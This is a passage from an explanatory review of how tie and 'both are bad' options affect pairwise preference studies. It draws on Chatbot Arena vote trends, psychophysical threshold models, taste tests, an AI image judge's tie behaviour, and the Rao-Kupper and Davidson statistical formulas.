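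A more expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap between audio and text. When listeners also heard the earlier conversation, giving each speaker a separate voice closed about 68%. The gap persisted with other, flatter voices.

A team planning a speech study should therefore not take its expected tie rate, or its cutoff for converting scores into ties, from a study of text. It also should not assume that listeners will prefer the same answers as readers, because the two groups' average scores favored the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as coin flips would.

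### Rejections became more common while models stood still

A vote of "both are bad" depends on the rater's own standard, which may change over time. Chen and colleagues looked for such a change in a public log of Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models that should have stayed the same throughout, which were dated versions and models with fixed, downloadable weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They compared each pair only with itself at other times, so that the arrival of new models could not create a trend.

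The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share of ordinary ties did not measurably change. The "both are bad" votes displaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the "both are bad" share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

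Rejections made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period the models improved enough that an average one from the later month would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the earlier month. Raters had apparently become harder to please at about the same pace, which a visitor to the site could not have seen in the overall figures.

Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share held steady from January to August 2024, even as rejections rose by about 14 points. The share's monthly trend was 0.00 points, and the 95% interval for its total change over those months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. In 2023 the share was less stable and at one point stood 9.4 points below its starting level, so the finding of a steady ranking rests on 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

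Harder prompts, changes to the voting page or different voters could also produce more rejections. Chen and colleagues re-estimated the trend under conditions where it should weaken or disappear if one of these fully explained it.

| Votes used | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
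| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Only trends between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

In the rows on voters, the trend persists when each voter is compared only with themselves, so it can't be explained solely by stricter newcomers replacing lenient early users. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, so people seem to have raised their standards outside the site too, perhaps by using better models elsewhere. Voters were no harsher right after a battle that included a strong model, which suggests that they adjusted slowly rather than reacting to the contrast with the previous battle.

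The evidence on prompts is weaker. The log contains no prompt text, only labels such as language, code and difficulty, and these explain about 2% of the variation in rejections on a given pair. People could have begun to ask harder questions in ways the labels miss. Votes on frequently repeated prompts are a better test. They give an estimated rise of 1.61 points a month, but the standard error is 0.96, so the result is compatible with no rise. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, so "the same voter" may sometimes be a household or an office.

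Stricter voters probably explain much of the rise in the rejection rate, though an undetected change in prompts could account for some of it. Either way, a rejection in 2024 did not mean the same as a rejection in 2023, and anyone who reads the rate as a measure of model quality would be misled into thinking that seventeen of the eighteen models with enough votes had got worse.

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each of the eighteen models, they used pairs without that model to estimate the monthly change in rejections, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A platform can do the same if it keeps some unchanged models in circulation as a reference.

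### What a two-button form loses and avoids

On Chatbot Arena, voters rejected both answers about one time in six. A two-button form would have recorded each of those votes as a win for one answer, hiding how often voters were dissatisfied and that this was becoming more common.

An advantage of the two-button form is that it records no rejections, which can distort the ranking. Suppose the stronger of two unchanged models always wins 66.5% of the decisive votes and ordinary ties stay at 19% of all votes, while rejections rise from 10% to 24%, roughly the increase seen in 2024. If each tie or rejection counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, although neither the models nor voters' preferences between them have changed. If only decisive votes count, the lead stays at 119 points.

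A forced choice might not reproduce that steady lead, which comes from raters who chose to name a winner. With two buttons, raters who found both answers unacceptable would also have to vote. The lead would hold if they preferred the stronger model's answer as often as other raters did, but it would shrink from 83 points to 66, as before, if they split evenly. Arena's log cannot show which would happen, because a rater who presses "both are bad" does not record which answer was less bad.

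Chen and colleagues recommend that every comparison include a forced choice between the answers and a separate judgment of whether they are acceptable. This adds a click or two, but it would show which answer dissatisfied raters prefer and keep changes in what raters consider acceptable from affecting the choice. Locking the choice before the acceptability question appears, as the speech study in India did with its overall vote, would stop that judgment from influencing the choice. The two questions still do not record indifference between two acceptable answers.

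## What raters do when they see no difference and must choose

If there is no tie button, a rater who finds two outputs equally good still votes for one of them. Thurstone's theory does not cover this case.

An undecided rater may choose at random, follow a preference too faint to put into words, or fall back on a habit such as picking the output on the left. Random choices add noise, faint preferences add information, and habits can distort the ranking, but all three are recorded the same way, as a vote for A or B.

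### From impression to vote

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes how people compare two simple stimuli, such as striped patches of different contrast. It adds the tie threshold to Thurstone's account, so the observer names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds the threshold. Below it, the observer is undecided and presses a third button if there is one, or guesses if there isn't.

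Let d be the true difference in quality between outputs A and B, and t the tie threshold, both measured in units of the random spread in the perceived difference (σ√2 in Thurstone's formula). Then

P(rater names A) = Φ(d − t)

P(rater names B) = Φ(−d − t)

and everyone else is undecided. With d = 0.25 and t = 0.5, 40% of raters name A, 23% name B and 37% are undecided. If the threshold were zero, so that every rater acted on the slightest difference, A would win 60% of the votes.

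The share of undecided raters depends little on how close the outputs are in quality. With the same threshold, it is 38% for two equally good outputs and 37% for the pair above. It falls to 31% for a pair that would split 75 to 25 under a zero threshold, and to 18% for one that would split 90 to 10. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found that the rating gap hardly affected the tie rate except among the most lopsided pairs.

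The main argument for a threshold above zero is that people report equality when allowed to. In *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, García-Pérez (2014) considers tasks in which people judge whether a sound or image lasted as long as an earlier one. If people could detect every difference, however small, they would always answer "different", and they don't. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana add that it makes little sense to assume people have limited resolution when the buttons read "same" and "different" but perfect resolution when they read "first" and "second". Researchers who use forced choice seem to accept this in practice, since many explicitly tell participants to guess when unsure.

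The model also assumes that raters form an impression before they vote and that the available buttons don't influence it. That is plausible for a patch of stripes shown briefly, but less obviously true for two websites that a rater can keep inspecting. A rater who knows there is no tie button may look longer and find a real difference, which would make the forced vote better informed than the tie would have been.

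### What each kind of forced vote leaves in the data

The table gives A's share of all votes if the 37% of raters who are undecided in the example have to choose, under three assumptions about how they choose. The last column describes a rater who sees the same pair twice, with left and right swapped, and is undecided both times.

| How undecided raters vote | A's share when on the left | A's share when on the right | Both together | Second vote on the swapped pair |
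|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a fair coin | 59% | 59% | 59% | Same output half the time |
| By a faint preference | 60% | 60% | 60% | Same output more than half the time, if the preference lasts |
| Always for the left | 77% | 40% | 59% | Always the other output |

A study that reports only the combined share cannot distinguish these cases, because 59% and 60% are so close and nobody knows in advance what A's share should be. Splitting the votes by position reveals a habit of choosing the left-hand output, but it doesn't show whether the other guesses were random or reflected faint preferences. To find that out, the study needs to repeat pairs or ask raters directly whether they were undecided.

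Position also gives a rough lower limit on the number of guesses. Suppose each output appears on the left half the time, and let U be the share of undecided votes and g the probability that an undecided rater picks the left. Then

share of all votes for the left = ½ + U × (g − ½)

If 52% of votes go to the left output and guessing is the only cause of the imbalance, at least 4% of the votes were guesses, because it would take that many even if every guess went left. The true share could be far higher, since guesses split evenly between left and right don't add to the imbalance. An even split is therefore not evidence that raters could see a difference.

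### Two explanations for the same votes

Position bias can also arise without guessing, if a rater is never undecided but votes for the output on the right only when it seems clearly better. If that rater requires a margin of more than 0.5 in the example, A wins 77% of votes when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. Raters who are undecided 37% of the time and always guess left produce the same percentages.

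Forced-choice votes cannot distinguish these two raters, however many are collected. A tie button would quickly distinguish them, because one rater would use it for 37% of votes and the other would never use it.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 observers with known thresholds and habits to examine how much this ambiguity affects estimates. Each simulated observer judged 11 levels of a stimulus 40 times in each order, making 880 judgments in all. The three-button data gave good estimates of the observers' characteristics. The two-button data gave less accurate estimates of sensitivity and very poor estimates of the thresholds, because many combinations of threshold and guessing habit fitted the same answers equally well. Asking only whether the stimuli were the same or different gave results in between.

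The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends on how indecisive the simulated observers were. At the thresholds used in the simulation, they would have been undecided on at least 84% of comparisons between two identical stimuli. Votes on generative models contain far fewer ties, so a third button should improve those studies less.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana re-analysed older data from two people who had compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines in both formats, with 100 trials at each length in each arrangement. A vertical line looks longer than a horizontal one of the same length, so a model that assumes orientation has no effect on perceived length should fit badly. That model fitted the three-button answers very badly, but it fitted the two-button answers about as well as a model that included the effect.

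This happened because, under the model, undecided observers can guess in favour of the vertical line wherever it appears. Their answers are then the same as if that line really looked longer to them. The analysis could rule out the false account only by assuming that the observers were never undecided, and two-button data cannot be used to check that assumption.

The same problem arises when undecided raters share a habit that depends on the outputs themselves, such as picking the more colorful website. Counting those votes makes sense if the ranking is meant to predict what people pick, but not if it is meant to measure which output they can see is better.

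A tie button doesn't eliminate position bias. In a three-button experiment on detecting faint patches, one of three observers was biased toward one interval, another toward the other, and the third showed no bias. But an analyst can measure an uneven threshold in such data without mistaking it for a guessing habit. Individual biases also tend to cancel across a crowd unless most raters share the same one.

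Either cause could explain the excess of left-hand votes Arena found in its direct chats. The position term Arena added to its formula works tolerably for both, because they shift the votes in nearly the same way. The term requires a record of which output was on the left, and any study should keep one.

### Guesses that beat chance

The best argument for forcing a choice is that people can judge a difference correctly without noticing it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested this in 1883 and 1884, with themselves as the only subjects. Psychologists of the time held that a difference below a certain size has no effect on judgment. Peirce and Jastrow reasoned in *On Small Differences in Sensation* that, if this were true, people forced to judge such a difference should be wrong as often as right.

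A converted post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip. In each trial the operator either increased the pressure slightly and then reduced it, or did the reverse, with the order set by the colors in a shuffled pack of cards. The subject, behind a screen, said which order the operator had used and rated his confidence from 0 to 3. A rating of zero, roughly the closest a forced choice can come to a tie vote, meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

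They gave this rating in most trials and were still right about two times in three.

| Subject and added weight | Zero-confidence judgments | Correct | Correct if they followed an unnoticed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15 to 60 g | 706 of 1,125 | 62% | 62% |
| Jastrow, 15 to 60 g | 1,123 of 1,975 | 70% | 67% |
| Jastrow, 5 to 20 g | 1,560 of 1,675 | 67% | 66% |

Luck cannot explain this. Even Peirce's result, the weakest, is six standard errors above half.

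The last column applies the threshold model to the published totals. The overall error rate determines d, and the share of zero ratings determines t. The model then predicts how often a zero-confidence judgment will be right if the subject follows whatever difference he perceived, however small. The calculation is rough because it pools three weights in each row, but every prediction is within three percentage points of the observed rate, while random guessing would give 50%. So the threshold seems to have affected which differences the two men were willing to report much more than which differences influenced their answers. This is evidence against the part of García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model in which undecided observers guess.

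Some caution is warranted because both subjects were highly practised and knew that every trial had a right answer. Each set of 25 trials used 12 cards of one color and 13 of the other, and in his later sessions Jastrow unconsciously began to count the two kinds of change and answer accordingly, which may have helped him a little. Peirce and Jastrow also conceded that a zero meant only that the subject noticed no leaning when he paid reasonable attention, not that he had no leaning at all.

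A bigger difficulty is that votes on outputs have no correct answer. A rater may have a real but slight preference for one poem while other raters slightly prefer the other. Such a preference helps a ranking only to the extent that raters share it.

Faint preferences are also weak evidence when the outputs are close. In the earlier example, undecided raters who follow their leaning favor A by only 53 to 47, compared with 64 to 36 among raters who pick a winner without being forced to. Combining the two groups' votes can weaken the evidence for A. With 1,000 raters, A's lead is 7.0 standard errors if only the 628 decisive votes count. If the undecided raters must also vote, the lead falls to 6.2 standard errors when they follow their leaning and 5.5 when they flip coins.

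By the same arithmetic, excluding undecided raters remains better for close pairs until those raters make up nearly four fifths of the total. Peirce and Jastrow showed that forced guesses contain information, but this doesn't mean that forcing raters to guess makes the comparison more precise. The calculation no longer holds if a tie button leads raters to stop looking early, because the button itself has then raised the threshold.

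### When people may decline to choose

In 2001 the psychophysicist Christian Kaernbach proposed an unforced-choice procedure for measuring sensory thresholds, in which people may answer "don't know". Consumer researchers have a more practical reason to consider unforced choices, since shoppers can usually leave without buying anything, while participants in experiments often have to pick a product.

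Dhar (1997) proposed that people are more likely to put off a choice when the options are close in attractiveness. Putting off a choice for this reason is more like declaring a tie than rejecting the options, and it fits Lee's finding that ordinary ties were more common between closely matched models. If the people who put off the choice would have split the same way as everyone else, letting them do so would not change the options' shares.

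People who would rather not choose apparently don't split in the same proportions as everyone else when they have to. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found in 2003 that forcing a choice shifts the shares between options, and in particular helps options that are middling in every respect, which people can pick to avoid a difficult trade-off. Suppose 100 shoppers who must choose split evenly between a safe product and a bold one. If 20 of them would rather buy nothing, and 15 of those 20 had picked the safe product, then letting them buy nothing lowers the safe product's share of purchases from 50% to about 44% (35 out of 80).

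Forcing a choice can affect willingness to pay as well as shares. Penn, Hu and Cox (2019), in *The Effect of Forced Choice with Constant Choice Experiment Complexity*, compared forced and unforced choices while controlling for differences in complexity between the two kinds of question, which had complicated earlier research. People's willingness to pay still differed between the formats, and the results favored the unforced design.

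These findings suggest a risk for votes on outputs, but purchases differ from votes in two ways. Buying nothing can mean that both products are unacceptable, which is closer to "both are bad" than to a tie. Buyers also spend money, while raters don't. Still, undecided raters could plausibly favor a conventional answer over one that is brilliant in one respect and weak in another. A ranking based on forced votes would then favor models that give inoffensive answers.

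### Preferences between identical samples

Taste tests suggest that a tie button does not reliably collect everyone without a preference, so some of the remaining votes may not reflect a perceived difference in quality. Food researchers sometimes serve a placebo pair, two identical samples that the taster believes may differ, and offer "no preference" as an answer. Many people name a favorite anyway. In one such study, more than 70% did.

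Some of these tasters may have guessed because they thought a test must have a right answer, or because they didn't want to seem undiscerning. But the threshold model can produce the same figure without any guessing. Two sips of the same drink don't taste exactly alike, because the first affects how the second tastes and attention wanders in between. If t is 0.39, the random variation in impressions exceeds the threshold 70% of the time even when d is zero. The tasters would then be honestly reporting what they perceived.

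Whichever explanation is right, a decisive vote doesn't prove that a difference exists, and even when raters can choose a tie, the remaining votes may be unreliable. A placebo pair provides a baseline. If 70% of people name a winner between identical samples and 72% do so between two competing products, the rate of stated preferences is almost no help in telling whether the products differ. The direction of the votes is more useful, because preferences that arise from noise should split evenly once the researcher has balanced the serving order.

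The ASTM standard for paired preference tests, E2263, allows researchers either to require a choice or to offer a "no preference" option, so both formats are accepted practice in consumer testing.

A placebo pair, in which both items are the same, is harder to arrange for generated outputs than for drinks, because raters can see when two paragraphs are identical. A team could instead show two different outputs that one model produced for the same request. One may well be better than the other, so a preference on any single pair can be genuine. Over many such pairs, with the outputs randomly assigned to left and right, any consistent excess of wins for one side measures position bias. If ties are allowed, the tie rate shows how often raters choose a tie when both outputs come from the same model.

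### A machine judge with and without a tie option

Some evaluations replace human raters with an AI model that compares the outputs. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which ranks image generators and editors, directly tested whether such a judge should have a tie option. The default judge in its experiments is Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct, a small open model that can read images. The test used pairs of images that people had already labeled with a winner or a tie.

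On pairs where people had named a winner, the judge agreed with them 54.9% of the time when it could declare a tie and 83.9% when it could not.

| Human verdict | Judge agreed on the winner | Judge chose the other image | Judge declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
| Second image better | 54.0% | 6.8% | 39.2% |
| Tie | not applicable | not applicable | 65.4% |

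The judge rarely contradicted people. Almost all its lost accuracy came from calling ties where people had a preference. Li and colleagues attribute this to "laziness bias", a tendency to use the tie option to avoid difficult comparisons. When the judge was forced to choose, about three quarters of those ties became correct answers, assuming its other verdicts stayed the same. So the judge, like Peirce and Jastrow, had usable information about pairs it had called ties.

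The comparison's design nevertheless favors forced choice, because it leaves out every pair that people called a tie. On those pairs, the judge with a tie option was right 65.4% of the time, while a judge that must name a winner can never be right. Counting all pairs, the two formats would be equally accurate if people had called 31% of them ties, and allowing ties would be more accurate above that share. However, a team that only wants to know which model is ahead may not care how well the judge recognizes ties.

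GenArena shows the judge each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, and forbids a tie both times. If the judge picks the same image twice, that image wins. If it picks different images, GenArena records a tie, which means that the difference was negligible or that the judge's choice depended on position. Either is a good reason not to credit one model with a win. A machine can easily judge each pair twice, but a person would remember the pair, so a study with human raters would have to separate the two showings by many other votes or give the swapped version to someone else.

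The 29-point gain is good evidence about this particular judge but weak evidence about how people would behave. The judge declared ties on nearly 40% of pairs that people could tell apart, while the tasters named favorites among identical samples. Other AI judges may also behave differently, since their use of a tie option could depend on the model's ability and the wording of the instructions.

To measure its own raters' habits, a team can ask those who press "tie" which output they would pick if they had to. The team keeps the original tie on record and uses the follow-up answers to see whether undecided raters lean toward the output that other raters prefer, toward one side of the screen, or neither way. Reliably detecting a lean as slight as the 53 to 47 in the example would take about 2,100 follow-up answers on similar pairs. The team should ask the question after only a random sample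 of ties, because raters who learn that every tie leads to another click may stop reporting them.

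## Counting the votes with and without ties

The Bradley-Terry formula accepts only wins and losses, so an analyst with ties in the data must discard them, divide them between the models, or use a formula that also predicts them. Forced-choice data doesn't require this decision because raters who would have called a tie had to vote for one of the outputs.

### One hundred raters, counted four ways

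With 100 raters instead of 1,000, the example that closed the first section has 36 who prefer A, 24 who prefer B, and 40 who would press "tie" if they could.

| What happens to the 40 | A's share | A's lead in Elo points | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst drops them | 60% | 70 | 1.55 |
| The analyst gives each model half a vote | 56% | 42 | 1.55 |
| They must choose, and guess at random | 56% on average | 42 | 1.2 |
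| They must choose, and lean 60 to 40 towards A | 60% | 70 | 2.0 |

The test statistic is A's lead divided by the typical lead that chance would produce if raters had no overall preference. Analysts usually look for at least 1.96, a value that chance exceeds in one direction or the other only 5% of the time. Only the last row reaches that threshold.

These numbers come from scoring each vote for A as +1, each vote for B as −1 and each tie as 0. A's lead is 36 − 24 = 12. If the 60 decisive votes were coin flips, their sum would typically be about √60, or 7.75, away from zero, and 12/7.75 is 1.55. Ties don't affect the lead or the chance variation, so the test gives the same result whether the analyst drops them or splits them. Random guesses in place of ties also add nothing to the lead on average, but they do add chance variation. With 100 coin flips, the typical distance from zero is 10,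 so the statistic falls to 12/10, or 1.2.

If the totals of 56 wins and 44 losses include half votes, a program that treats them as 100 full votes will also calculate 1.2, but its confidence intervals will be about 29% too wide. Resampling the original votes, ties included, avoids this mistake.

Half-vote coding is common in research on language models, but researchers differ on which votes they code this way. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses it for both kinds of tie in 1,689 human votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses it for ordinary ties in Arena's data but discards "both are bad" votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena's own version, which gives ties an adjustable weight. As an alternative, the Arena team suggested setting the weight to zero, which drops the ties.

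### When forcing a choice gives stronger evidence

In the example, one forced-choice result is weaker than the result from dropping ties and one is stronger, because the 40 undecided raters vote differently in each.

Let t now stand for the tie rate, d for A's lead as a share of all votes, and q for the share of would-be tiers who pick A when they have to choose. In the example, t is 0.40 and d is 0.12. With n raters, a forced choice gives A an expected lead of n(d + t(2q − 1)), and chance variation is about √n. Dropping ties leaves a lead of nd and chance variation of √(n(1 − t)). Dividing each lead by its chance variation and cancelling √n shows that forcing gives the larger statistic when

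d + t(2q − 1) > d / √(1 − t)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.155, so q must exceed about 0.544. Forcing a choice therefore gives slightly stronger evidence than dropping the ties if 22 of the 40 voters who would have called a tie pick A, but weaker evidence if only 21 do.

The condition is easier to remember in another form. Let p be A's share of the decisive votes and s the square root of 1 − t. Then forcing is better when

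(2q − 1) / (2p − 1) > s / (1 + s)

The left-hand side compares how strongly the raters who would have chosen a tie lean towards A with how strongly the other raters do. The right-hand side is close to 0.5 when ties are rare, 0.44 at a tie rate of 40% and 0.39 at 60%. The raters who would have chosen a tie therefore need to lean a little under half as strongly as the others. Faint preferences like those Peirce and Jastrow found in their own low-confidence judgments might be enough.

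The rule applies to fairly close pairs and assumes that raters look equally carefully with and without a tie button. It also doesn't explain why raters lean toward one output, because a shared habit, such as picking the longer answer, can raise q as easily as a faint perception of quality can.

Estimating q requires people who vote in both formats. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*. Online workers saw two images for five seconds and said which contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each worker made 40 comparisons with two buttons and instructions to guess when undecided, and 40 with an added "not sure" button. After the team removed unreliable workers, 235 remained.

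| Buttons | Right | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6,695 | not offered | 2,637 |
| Two and "not sure" | 6,092 | 931 | 2,309 |

If the workers would otherwise have answered alike in both formats, the 931 "not sure" answers correspond to 603 extra right answers under forced choice, or 65%. That is above 61%, the break-even rate at which both formats would give the same test statistic. But the 65% comes from the difference between two noisy totals, and its rough 95% interval runs from 51% to 78%. The test statistics are 42.0 for forced choice and 41.3 after dropping the "not sure" answers, so for practical purposes the two formats performed equally well.

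As in Peirce and Jastrow's experiment, undecided people apparently did better than chance, but here too every question had a correct answer. The tie rate was also only 10%, which limits how much either format could gain.

### When the order changes

So far A has stayed ahead, and only the size and certainty of its lead have changed. With three or more models, how ties are treated can also change the ranking.

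Suppose models X and Y each face the same reference model in 1,000 votes. X ties in 10% of all its votes and wins 70% of the decisive ones. Y ties in 50% of all its votes and wins 75% of the decisive ones.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 630 | 375 |
| Losses | 270 | 125 |
| Ties | 100 | 500 |
| Share after dropping ties | 70% | 75% |
| Share with half votes | 68% | 62.5% |
| Average share if undecided raters guess at random | 68% | 62.5% |

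Y ranks first by 44 Elo points when ties are dropped, but X ranks first by 42 when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Collecting more votes cannot resolve this disagreement, because both calculations exactly describe the same totals.

In a forced choice, the order depends on the undecided raters. Y comes first with 75% if they lean towards each model as strongly as the other raters do, but X comes first if they guess. The order switches when they lean 0.52 times as strongly as the other raters. A two-button study would report one of these orders without showing that it depended on undecided raters.

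The right order depends partly on what the ranking is for. A company replacing the reference model might care how many more people would be pleased than disappointed. X is better by that standard, with a net gain of 36 people in every 100, compared with 25 for Y. Y is better for someone who wants to know which model gives the better answer when the answers noticeably differ.

It also depends on why the ties occurred. Y might be an updated version of the reference model that often gives nearly the same answer, in which case the ties reflect how Y behaves. Or Y might have received more easy prompts, on which most models tie, and half votes would then penalize it for the prompts it happened to receive. Giving X and Y the same prompts rules out the second explanation.

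The gap in most studies will be smaller than 10% against 50%, and a smaller gap reverses the order only if the models are closer. Readers can check for a reversal if a study publishes the wins, losses, ties and rejections for each pair, but not if it publishes only a rating or win rate.

### Two formulas that predict ties

Statisticians worked out alternatives to dropping and splitting ties decades ago. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 with the idea of a tie threshold. Writing ξ for a model's strength, as before, and η for the threshold, their formula is

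P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B − η))

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_B − ξ_A − η))

and the remaining probability is a tie. If η is zero, ties disappear and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula is left.

R. R. Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970. With π = e^ξ for each model and a tie parameter ν,

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

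*Paired comparisons with ties* defines the tie probability as ν times the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. The model has no threshold. The parameter ν only controls how common ties are, and A's odds against B among the decisive votes are π_A to π_B for any value of ν.

Both formulas reproduce the 36, 24 and 40 of the worked example exactly, because each has two adjustable numbers for the pair. In Rao and Kupper's formula, η is 0.86 and the difference in strength is 0.289, or 50 Elo points. In Davidson's, ν is 1.36 and the difference is 0.405, or 70 points, which is also the difference after dropping ties.

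The two formulas predict different results without a tie button. Setting η to zero in Rao and Kupper's formula gives A 57% of the votes, which means that the voters who would have chosen a tie split about 53 to 47. Setting ν to zero in Davidson's formula gives A 60%, so those voters split 60 to 40. The break-even share for A among these voters is 54.4%, which is between the two predictions. An analyst who accepts Rao and Kupper's formula should therefore offer a tie button and drop the ties, while one who accepts Davidson's should force a choice. The votes on a single pair are not enough to determine which formula is right.

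The dot experiment tests this prediction directly but imprecisely. Rao and Kupper's formula predicts that about 52% of the "not sure" answers would have been right under forced choice, and Davidson's predicts about 70%, when each is applied separately to each number of dots. The estimate of 65% is closer to Davidson's prediction, but its interval includes both.

Food scientists have tested the threshold model in its Thurstone form, which predicts that forced votes and votes with a "no difference" option will give the same distance between two products. In *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models using both a model system* (2004), tasters compared salt solutions in both formats. The average distances were 1.66 with forced choice and 1.54 with the option, in units of the spread σ, which correspond to winning about 88% and 86% of forced votes. If undecided tasters had guessed at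 random, the forced-choice distance should have been smaller, so the result gives some support to the view that they followed faint differences. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff describe how to calculate this version's standard errors and the chance that a planned study will detect a difference in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*.

The two formulas predict different tie rates for unequal models, so data from many pairs can help to choose between them. With the parameters above, both predict slightly over 40% ties between two equal models. For a pair that would split 90 to 10 if ties were not allowed, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts 16% ties and Davidson's predicts 29%.

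A tie formula does not settle the order of X and Y either. If both pairs share one tie parameter, Davidson's formula and Rao and Kupper's both put X first. If each pair has its own parameter, Davidson's formula puts Y first by 44 Elo points, and Rao and Kupper's puts X first by 8. Some researchers therefore report more than one analysis. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), for example, ranks its models once with half votes and once with Davidson's formula.

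### Different thresholds for different chatbots

In their original form, both formulas use the same tie parameter for all pairs. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested them on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs. About 20% of the votes were ties, and a single parameter could not reproduce how the tie rate varied from pair to pair.

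Giving every pair its own parameter would add 3,455 numbers to estimate, many of them from few votes. The team's compromise, the factored tie model, builds each pair's threshold from contributions by its two chatbots:

η_AB = g_A · φ_B + g_B · φ_A

Here g_A is a short list of numbers that the analyst estimates for chatbot A, and φ_A is a list of the same length that the team fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. So a chatbot whose answers often resemble its rivals' can have a high threshold in many pairs without a separate estimate for each pair. The length of the lists, called the number of factors, controls how flexible the model is. For the 129 chatbots, ten factors add 1,290 numbers to estimate, and twenty add 2,580.

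Ameli and colleagues measured the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. They measured it first on the votes used for fitting, then on a tenth of the data they had held back.

| Rao-Kupper version | Error in ties, fitted data | Error in ties, held-back data |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 1 factor | 99.2 | 74.3 |
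| 10 factors | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 factors | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Ten factors roughly halve the error on held-back data compared with a single threshold. Twenty factors overfit, matching the original votes even better but predicting new ones about as badly as a single threshold. Davidson's formula shows the same pattern, with held-back errors of 70.0 for one parameter, 31.4 for ten factors and 73.4 for twenty.

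The improvement in fit of two orders of magnitude that Ameli and colleagues describe applies to each chatbot's overall tie rate. For individual pairs, the table shows at most about a sixfold reduction, and only on the fitted data. On a measure that counts every held-back pair equally, the ten-factor model did no better than a single threshold, so its gain seems to come mostly from pairs with many votes. Its error in predicting losses also rose from 29.1 to 38.6, while its error in predicting wins fell from 54.5 to 26.3.

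Predicting ties better changed the ranking little. The top chatbots kept stable positions across the 12 versions the team compared in detail, which included fits that dropped, split or modelled ties. Lower-ranked chatbots moved more. Across all 30 versions, the rankings differed mainly by whether the model allowed the random variation in two chatbots' performance to be correlated, and less by how it handled ties.

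This is reassuring for large public rankings, where each chatbot meets many opponents on many prompts and extreme tie rates tend to average out. That averaging doesn't happen in a small study where two models each face one reference. Such a study also has too few pairs to estimate a factored model, so its most useful check is probably to report the result both with ties dropped and with ties counted as half votes.

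### What half votes do to distances

Counting ties as half votes brings the ratings closer together, even when it doesn't change their order. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk measured this effect in a simulation of 10,000 experiments. Their unit of distance is the gap at which 75% of observers pick the better of two images. The simulated observers declared no preference when the difference they perceived was below a threshold, which varied around 0.7 units with a standard deviation of 0.3. The analysis then split each tie into two half votes and rounded the totals to whole numbers.

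Allowing ties gave narrower confidence intervals than forced choice and made differences easier to detect. But it always underestimated the distances, by enough to make the overall error larger despite the gain in precision.

Counting each tie as half a vote for each image can underestimate the distance between them. When two images are one unit apart, 75% of forced-choice votes go to the better one. If voters instead declare a tie whenever they perceive a difference of less than 0.7 units, 58% choose the better image, 13% choose the worse one, and 29% declare a tie. Splitting the ties equally gives the better image 73% of the votes. The scaling formula converts this to a distance of 0.90 instead of 1, and collecting more votes does not correct the error.

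In the same figures, half votes shrink the lead by about 9%, from 50 points to 45, but shrink the chance variation by about 18%. This strengthens a test of whether one image is better than the other, but biases the estimate of how much better it is. The bias may not matter for a study that only needs to rank the images and in which all pairs have similar thresholds.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise using two buttons partly because their software cannot model ties. They note that a tie model could remove the bias, but estimating one would require extra votes on placebo pairs. The conditions in their simulation also favor forced choice. The simulated observers without a tie button followed every difference they perceived, however small. None of them guessed or preferred the left side, although either habit would have weakened the forced votes too.

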